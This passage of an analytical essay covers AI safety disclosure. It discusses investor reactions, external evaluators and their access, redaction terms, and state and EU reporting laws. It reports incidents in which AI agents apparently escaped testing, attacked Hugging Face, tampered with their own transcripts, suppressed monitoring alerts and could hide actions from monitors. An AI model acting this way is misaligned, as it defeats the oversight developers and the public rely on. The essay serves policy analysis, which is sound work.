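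Jiang and co-authors (2026) found that prices fell less after incidents whose risks the company had disclosed. This is what one would expect from the example if investors read warnings and adjust their estimates. But the study measures the reaction to the incident, so it doesn't show that anyone reacted to the warning when it came out.

Other explanations are also plausible. Larger companies are more likely to warn about AI, and a single incident usually matters less to them. A warning can also weaken a later shareholder lawsuit, so investors may expect a smaller legal bill even if they had never read the warning. If that is the reason, a company would benefit from boilerplate almost as much as from a precise warning.

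Even the effect of a single incident can be hard to isolate. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after people noticed that its chatbot Bard had given a wrong answer about a telescope in an advertisement. But Google also held an AI presentation that day, which disappointed many viewers, and Microsoft had announced a rival search product the day before. Investors may have been much more worried about competition than about the wrong answer.

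To measure how investors react to a warning, researchers would look at how the share price moved on the day the warning first appeared. This rarely works for annual reports, because a new sentence about AI appears alongside hundreds of pages of other information. It is also a problem for Anthropic's prospectus, because there was no public share price before it. In the mine-safety study, researchers could isolate the effect of disclosure because companies had to announce each imminent danger order separately. A separate filing for AI incidents would make a similar study possible.

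### What shareholders ask for, and whether they can get it

Shareholders can also ask for information directly by proposing a resolution at a company's annual meeting. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, for a report on how the company uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. A similar proposal at Netflix that June won 43.3%. Both failed, and such resolutions are usually advisory, but boards find votes of this size hard to ignore.

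Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, supported the Apple proposal. In a 2023 statement on responsible AI, it asked companies for board accountability, transparency and sound risk management. A company could meet most of these requests by describing its committees and policies, without disclosing how its models performed on safety tests. Investors who want test results, incident rates or safety budgets will have to ask for them specifically.

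Such a proposal would have little chance at Anthropic without the founders' support. The seven co-founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. If a proposal for an annual report on safety spending won 37.5% of the other votes, the level of support seen at Apple, but the founders opposed it, its total would be about 19%. A board could dismiss that much more easily than 37.5%.

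Ordinary shareholders don't choose most of the directors either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. The trustees have a clearer reason and more power than ordinary investors to act on a warning about harm to the public. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

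## External evaluators: who checks, who pays and who may publish

Shareholders and trustees can't test a frontier model themselves, so they rely on people who can, most of whom work for the developer. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal, so outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per card.

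Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators receive money from a developer whose models they help to evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide much of the visible funding. The study found significantly more concentration than would arise if funders chose evaluators at random.

The 68% covers only what developers chose to cite, so it leaves out tests outsiders ran after release and tests a developer preferred to ignore. Counting tests also gives an afternoon of outside testing the same weight as two months. The study is good evidence that few organisations do this work, but weaker evidence of how thoroughly they check.

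### What an audit of a developer would involve

Testing a developer's models would miss much of what could go wrong at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that outsiders with secure access to non-public information audit the whole company. These audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

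For each risk, the auditor would verify what the company says and judge whether its practices are good enough. Suppose a company states that only 20 employees can copy a model's weights. The auditor would check the access records to see whether the number is right. It would then compare the arrangement with the company's own policy, the law and industry best practice, because 20 might be too many even if the number is accurate.

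Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine computing hardware, how managers make safety decisions, and models the company uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack six months later supports auditing internal models, since the agents came from one of OpenAI's own tests.

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), roughly comparable to the "limited" and "reasonable" levels of assurance used for sustainability reports.

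| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, and mainly to judge the properties of one system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and a view of risks across the company | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
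| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No auditor can currently rule out that a developer has misled it in some important way. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had missed the gaps, they would have unknowingly based their conclusions on a less complete record.

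Audit findings also go out of date, because a developer may change a model or the software around it within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get some of the extra work. That is a reason to scrutinise the proposal, though the paper also recommends a body that could discipline auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

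### Tests, reviews and certificates

A company can say that outsiders have checked it whether they tested a model, reviewed its safety argument or certified its management system, but these checks support very different conclusions.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a beginner make a biological weapon, and an outside tester finds that the model does badly on hard biology questions. A reader can conclude that this version of the model did badly with this set-up. Someone with better tools or more time might get better answers from it, and the next version might do better with the same set-up.

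A reviewer starts from the developer's own argument. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains two terms OpenAI uses for this. A "safety claim" is a specific assertion that evidence can test. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument that the company manages the risks of an activity adequately, and it must state the remaining uncertainty. If a reviewer endorses the safety case for the biology claim, a reader can believe that the conclusion follows from the evidence the reviewer saw, but the reviewer may not have repeated any of the tests.

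Certification examines the model less directly. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certifier checks that these arrangements exist and that staff follow them.

A certificate gives readers reason to believe that somebody at the company is responsible for assessing the biology risk and that the company keeps records of the assessment. It doesn't show whether the assessment was right. Two developers could both be certified even if one would tolerate far more danger than the other. A certificate still helps a business choose between suppliers, particularly small suppliers that publish little else, provided the business checks which parts of each supplier the certificate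 covers.

OpenAI recommends that an evaluation report state which claim the test was meant to examine. This would prevent the most common mistake in reading outside tests, which is to treat a narrow test as a judgment of the whole company.

### From a pledge to signed contracts

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside it with access comparable to an employee's. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase "employee-like access".

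Neither man could point to an established way of doing this. Six days later, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for access or reporting and no settled funding system.

Later that month, Donald Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures. One is a pledge by the companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could plausibly keep the pledge by hiring one firm for one narrow test.

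Companies and evaluators have since announced the following arrangements. Anthropic is also in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

| Developer and evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six METR employees have hardware, office space and systems roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
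| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited to that task | SecureBio needs approval |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Test models and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
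| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's September principles allow redaction requests and time for fixes |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on models used only internally |
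| OpenAI and Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the September promises. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists what METR can't see: customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The lack of access to the architecture could matter to a safety assessment, but METR's access is otherwise broad. Going by the outline of the assurance levels, this arrangement looks closer to AAL-2 and OpenAI's pilots to AAL-1.

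OpenAI's agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, one of the evaluators, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

In September, OpenAI wanted assessors to ask whether its teams followed the conditions in their safety cases. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four November projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he considers all four worth doing.

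OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. A company might reasonably start small with evaluators who will see its most valuable secrets, but then OpenAI should not have promised them employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's statement that the projects support its commitments under the White House accord, which is probably true because the accord requires so little.

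### The conditions evaluators ask for

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluation, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It had more than 100 signatories at first and more than 200 by October, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for evaluators who are independent of the company, control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. It also calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, so that readers can see where their conclusions differ.

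The Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions for an evaluation. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the terms of its work at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could see which ones chose their own tests and which worked from a list the company approved. Readers who know about a restriction can give the conclusion less weight, although documenting the restriction doesn't remove it.

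The letter lets companies pay evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. It rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns, governs or does other significant business with. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

Faculty is a harder case. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If much of that deployment work involves Claude, Accenture would have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, and the arrangement would fail the letter's test.

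Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's project looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but a team that mainly helps OpenAI's researchers debug their models is not checking OpenAI on the public's behalf.

Evaluators that refuse the companies' money have to find it elsewhere. If several rely on the same large donor and it changes its priorities, several developers could lose their outside checks at once. Donors may also share a point of view. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

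This criticism applies to some findings more than others. An evaluator whose backers fear catastrophe may be too ready to see danger, so an evaluator with different backers should check its warnings. For the same reason, its conclusion that a model is safe enough is better evidence than the same conclusion from a firm hoping for more business.

Funding evaluations one project at a time creates a further problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines AI evaluation in African countries, found that short projects can produce excellent individual evaluations but don't pay for a permanent team that follows a model through its updates and builds up expertise. OpenAI's pilots, which last for weeks or months, have the same weakness. A model may change a good deal between the end of Transluce's six weeks and its next evaluation.

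*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) recommends public funding for institutes legally insulated from the companies they evaluate, and better pay for the experts who write and judge the tests. These institutes would depend on governments rather than donors or developers. Governments may want a national champion to look safe, so the institutes' independence would also need protection from ministers.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible, but a company could also use it to keep out a critic. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

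That last term is a good substitute when full access isn't available, because it removes the doubt that protects silent developers in Dye's model.

Evaluators also need to choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors who merely validate an approach the company has already chosen. METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run that OpenAI picked. Even if it does that work very well, it may learn nothing about other models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with METR's October proposal, under which outsiders would ideally get access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

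### Who may approve a report

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking it on 5 October. Anthropic had apparently begun to soften its position by 8 October.

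Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

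Anthropic's later terms are consistent with its reply. It is developing three tiers of access, and only evaluators on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need approval before they publish. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

A company's right to approve publication can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders complete 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 30 of them. If companies block 20 of those 30 reports and allow the rest, readers see 80 reports, of which 10 describe a serious problem. The rate appears to be 12.5% instead of 30%. A public list of all reviews under way would at least show readers that 20 reports never appeared.

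One OpenAI project was more restrictive than the practice the company described to Reuters. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

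The Hugging Face report shows a subtler kind of influence. Besides accepting redactions, METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their drafting, editing and redacting were influenced by a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

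This honest admission is troubling because readers can't tell what a reviewer with no fear of losing access would have emphasised. The finished report was still critical, finding that the agents recognised the attack as unethical. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off. A contract that gives the evaluator complete editorial control doesn't remove this pressure if the company alone decides whether to offer another.

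The companies have also discussed having their own staff watch embedded teams work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Such a ban would make leaks to rivals less likely, but it would shrink an already small supply of evaluators. It would also stop the same people from applying the same method at two companies, which is one of the few ways to get comparable results.

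### What employees may tell an evaluator

Some of the information evaluators most need is not in any document. An employee may remember that a colleague raised an objection, or know that a test never worked properly. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over this kind of contact between employees and evaluators.

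The three fired OpenAI employees said the company's stated reasons were pretexts and that it had punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

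OpenAI said that the researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI later referred to an additional breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned in their statements.

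The public statements don't settle which account is right. Either way, OpenAI's remaining employees have learned that talking to an outside evaluator can put their jobs at risk. Unless they know precisely what they may say, the safest course is to say very little. The three researchers warned that their dismissal was already having this effect.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research could make employees even more cautious. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an employee who wants to report a manager's mistake is unlikely to want the company to know about the conversation first.

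Another rule lets Apollo publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because one employee may be mistaken or know only part of a story. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The confirmation rule is therefore tolerable, but the rule on unapproved conversations is much harder to defend. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

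Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages. With access, assessors could see what employees discussed at the time, and no employee would have to risk their job by telling them.

The open letter asks for protection from retaliation. For employees, that would mean a written statement of what they may tell an evaluator and a promise that the company won't punish them for sharing what it allows. For evaluators, it would mean that a company can't end a project early because of an unwelcome finding. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than arguing with the team under review, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

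### Protecting a secret without burying a finding

The good reasons for keeping details out of a system card, mainly to prevent misuse and protect trade secrets, also apply to an evaluator's report. Anthropic addresses this by showing evaluators such details and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. If a company feared that every secret it shared would leak, it would probably show evaluators much less, and their reports would be worse.

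A trade secret can also be evidence about risk. To find out whether training taught a model to deceive, an evaluator has to examine how the company trained it, and competitors would want the same information. If the company can redact anything confidential, it can remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion without objecting to the conclusion.

A workable rule would therefore separate a finding from the details behind it. The company could ask for the removal of a detail that would help an attacker or a competitor, but the evaluator could still report that a problem exists, how serious the evaluator thinks it is, and whether the company has fixed it. The report would mark each redaction and include the type of reason for it and whether it weakens the published evidence. An independent body would receive the full version and could overrule a redaction.

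The October summary on OpenAI's monitoring shows that evaluators can publish a serious and useful finding without telling attackers how to exploit the flaw. METR and Redwood reported that agents could have used a flaw to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also reported that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, and that they had not verified the patches. The rule would have added only a record of what OpenAI removed.

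Transluce's agreement already provides for some of this. Transluce can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would break the rule. Transluce could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public, if it found that an internal-only model had deceived its testers. The rule would let Transluce report the deception publicly while withholding the model's name and the details of the test.

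Sometimes a finding is dangerous to publish even without details, for example if just knowing that an unpatched flaw exists would help attackers. Delaying publication is then better than redacting the finding. OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable if the period has a fixed end. Without a deadline, a company that is slow to fix a problem could keep it secret for longer.

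## Reporting laws and regulators: what is done with the disclosures

Outside evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, but only a public authority can fine a developer or sue it on the public's behalf. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish much of what they used to publish by choice. The EU has similar rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in 2027, but companies themselves still write most of what is disclosed.

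### How company policies became California law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it and commissioned the expert advice that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then drew on the report to add disclosure rules to another of his bills, SB 53 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). SB 53 became law in September 2025 without the shutdown rule or many of the other provisions that had made SB 1047 controversial, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

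The case for starting with disclosure is that governments know too little to write good rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind the motto of Bommasani and colleagues. If a government acts too early, it may lock in bad policies, but if it waits, people may be seriously harmed. A disclosure law lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and it gives officials evidence for later laws. Two people who worked on that analysis have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives the companies' reports.

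California's legislature based SB 53 on what companies were already doing. The law's opening findings state that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer can meet one of the law's main duties with a system card.

### What SB 53 requires

The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, protect model weights and use outside assessors. They must follow the framework and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification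 within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

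The law recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to model weights or by loss of control over a model. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The last is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

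The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the deception category could apply. Some of the agents tampered with their own transcripts during a test of hacking skill, not deception, but OpenAI could argue that this didn't show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare case fits the definition even less. In California's first year of mandatory reporting, companies may therefore not have had to report any of the incidents that alarmed state officials. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes the high bar for reporting, and reports that Newsom asked state agencies in September how to extend the duty to loss-of-control incidents like these.

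The developer must report qualifying incidents within 15 days of "discovering" them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law doesn't define "discover". That could matter a lot when a developer misses alarms, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

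SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that makes a false statement, fails to report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect. For the smallest company in this group, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest it is a negligible share. The total could be higher if a court counts one misleading document as many violations.

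The law protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR about a badly run test would have to rely on other laws or on the company's permission.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to resemble California's SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using one template. New York's law differs mainly in its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

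The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, which adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026).

The EU's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Most large developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the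 Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require changes and impose fines.

| Law | What companies report | To whom | Does the public see it? | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frameworks, model reports, incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Frameworks and model reports, with redactions; incidents only as anonymised totals | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can investigate | $1 million per violation |
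| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, with incidents due in 72 hours | The public and a state office | Frameworks and model reports | The state office and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Much the same, plus audit results | The public and the state | Frameworks, model reports and some information on audits | An independent auditor from 2028, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
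| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Frameworks, model reports, serious incidents in 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | The AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |

The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation. The code's incident rules also fit the events of 2026 better, because they require companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt. However, the AI Act mainly governs models on the European market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

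The public sees less under the EU's system than under California's. In the EU, a company gives its full framework to officials, who can question it, and may publish only a summary. Companies in California publish the framework itself, but no official has to read it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

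### A common standard or the company's own

The state laws improve on the earlier voluntary frameworks by requiring every large developer to cover the same subjects. But the laws set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Each developer decides which test results would count as a warning and how it will respond.

Suppose developer A promises to hold back any model that gives a beginner useful help with a known virus, and developer B promises to hold back only a model that can design a new one. If both release a model that gives beginners useful help with known viruses, only A has broken the law. Readers who see that only A paid a penalty could easily conclude that B is more careful.

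This also gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. The law allows a company to make such a change if it publishes the new version with a justification, whereas breaking the old promise could have led to a penalty. There is no evidence that this was Anthropic's reason, and competition is enough to explain the change. But lawyers now have reason to advise developers to remove commitments they might not keep.

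An annual audit on the Illinois model doesn't solve this problem. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an audit of the developer's compliance, so an auditor could catch A's violation but would have nothing to report about B. If the auditor is independent enough to report what it finds, the audit would still be an improvement on California's approach, because someone would examine internal records every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

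The EU's code goes somewhat further towards a common measure by requiring every signatory to assess the same four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree and order changes. The most standardised EU disclosure is the summary of training data, which every provider has to publish using the AI Office's template.

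### When a voluntary statement breaks an older law

A company can already be liable for a safety claim that no law required it to make. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases over false claims about AI, against two investment advisers. Delphia paid $225,000 after falsely saying that it used its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments. Global Predictions paid $175,000 after calling itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

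The SEC could prove these cases because the claims were specific. Its examiners had the right to check whether Delphia fed client data into its system. A vague safety claim can't be tested this way, and checking a claim about a model's ability to help with bioweapons would require experts and access to the model.

Consumer-protection law applies even to companies that have no shareholders to mislead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements to customers, and in September 2024 it announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. A developer that advertised the results of a safety test it never ran would risk similar action. A true but incomplete system card would be harder to challenge, because the FTC would have to show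 that the omission was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The confirmation doesn't establish that any of them made a false statement.

California has gone further. On 16 November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in a case that rests on what the company told the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

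SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, yet the complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws instead. One plausible reason is that SB 53 provides only for a fine. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Under the unfair-competition law, the state also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

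The allegations are unproven, and at least one appears to conflict with the published record. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it, but OpenAI's own monitoring had raised an alarm on 19 July. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

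### Truer statements or fewer of them

Those reports are now evidence against OpenAI. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Two months before the lawsuit, OpenAI had promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The lawsuit may give the company a reason to reconsider that promise.

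On one view, this is how liability should work, because it backs up Verrecchia and Dye's assumption that published statements are true. On the opposing view, liability punishes companies for disclosing. A company that searches its records and describes the 20 incidents it finds gives a prosecutor 20 leads, while a rival that never searched gives none.

The earlier example of developers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 shows when each view is right. Publishing cost 10, and only developers above a bar of 20 published. Now let *c* be the full cost of publishing a true result, including the lawsuits it may attract, and let *s* be the penalty a developer can expect if it stays silent. A developer exactly at the bar *T* does equally well either way:

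$$T - c = \frac{T}{2} - s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = 2(c - s).$$

If the risk of lawsuits raises *c* from 10 to 20 and silence remains free, the bar rises from 20 to 40, and twice as many developers say nothing. If silence also costs 10, the bar returns to 20. Once silence costs as much as publishing, every developer publishes.

The size of *s* depends on how likely someone is to notice the silence. If the fine for concealing a result is 100 but the authorities catch only one concealment in 50, the expected penalty is 2. California is weak at detection because it has no routine inspections. An annual audit could greatly raise the chance of detection, even if the fine stayed the same.

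No one has measured well how liability has affected AI disclosures so far. Anthropic's prospectus, written under strict liability, was more specific than usual about break-ins that had already happened and vaguer about future dangers, so it gives some support both to those who think liability improves disclosure and to those who think it makes companies more guarded. The good-faith exception in SB 53 is a sensible compromise, because a developer that honestly misjudges a model's abilities has less to fear from publishing its judgement. California's older laws don't protect such statements as clearly, so Bonta's decision to use them could discourage the candour that SB 53's exception was written to protect.

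SB 53 also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Companies may write more frankly if journalists can't read the reports, although the Attorney General can. The public will get only anonymised totals, in a yearly report that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027. The law covers so few companies that useful detail in the yearly report might reveal which company it describes.

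### What officials have done with the reports

The subpoena has produced more information than the reporting duty. California Attorney General Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office says OpenAI then admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly described only a few incidents in detail.

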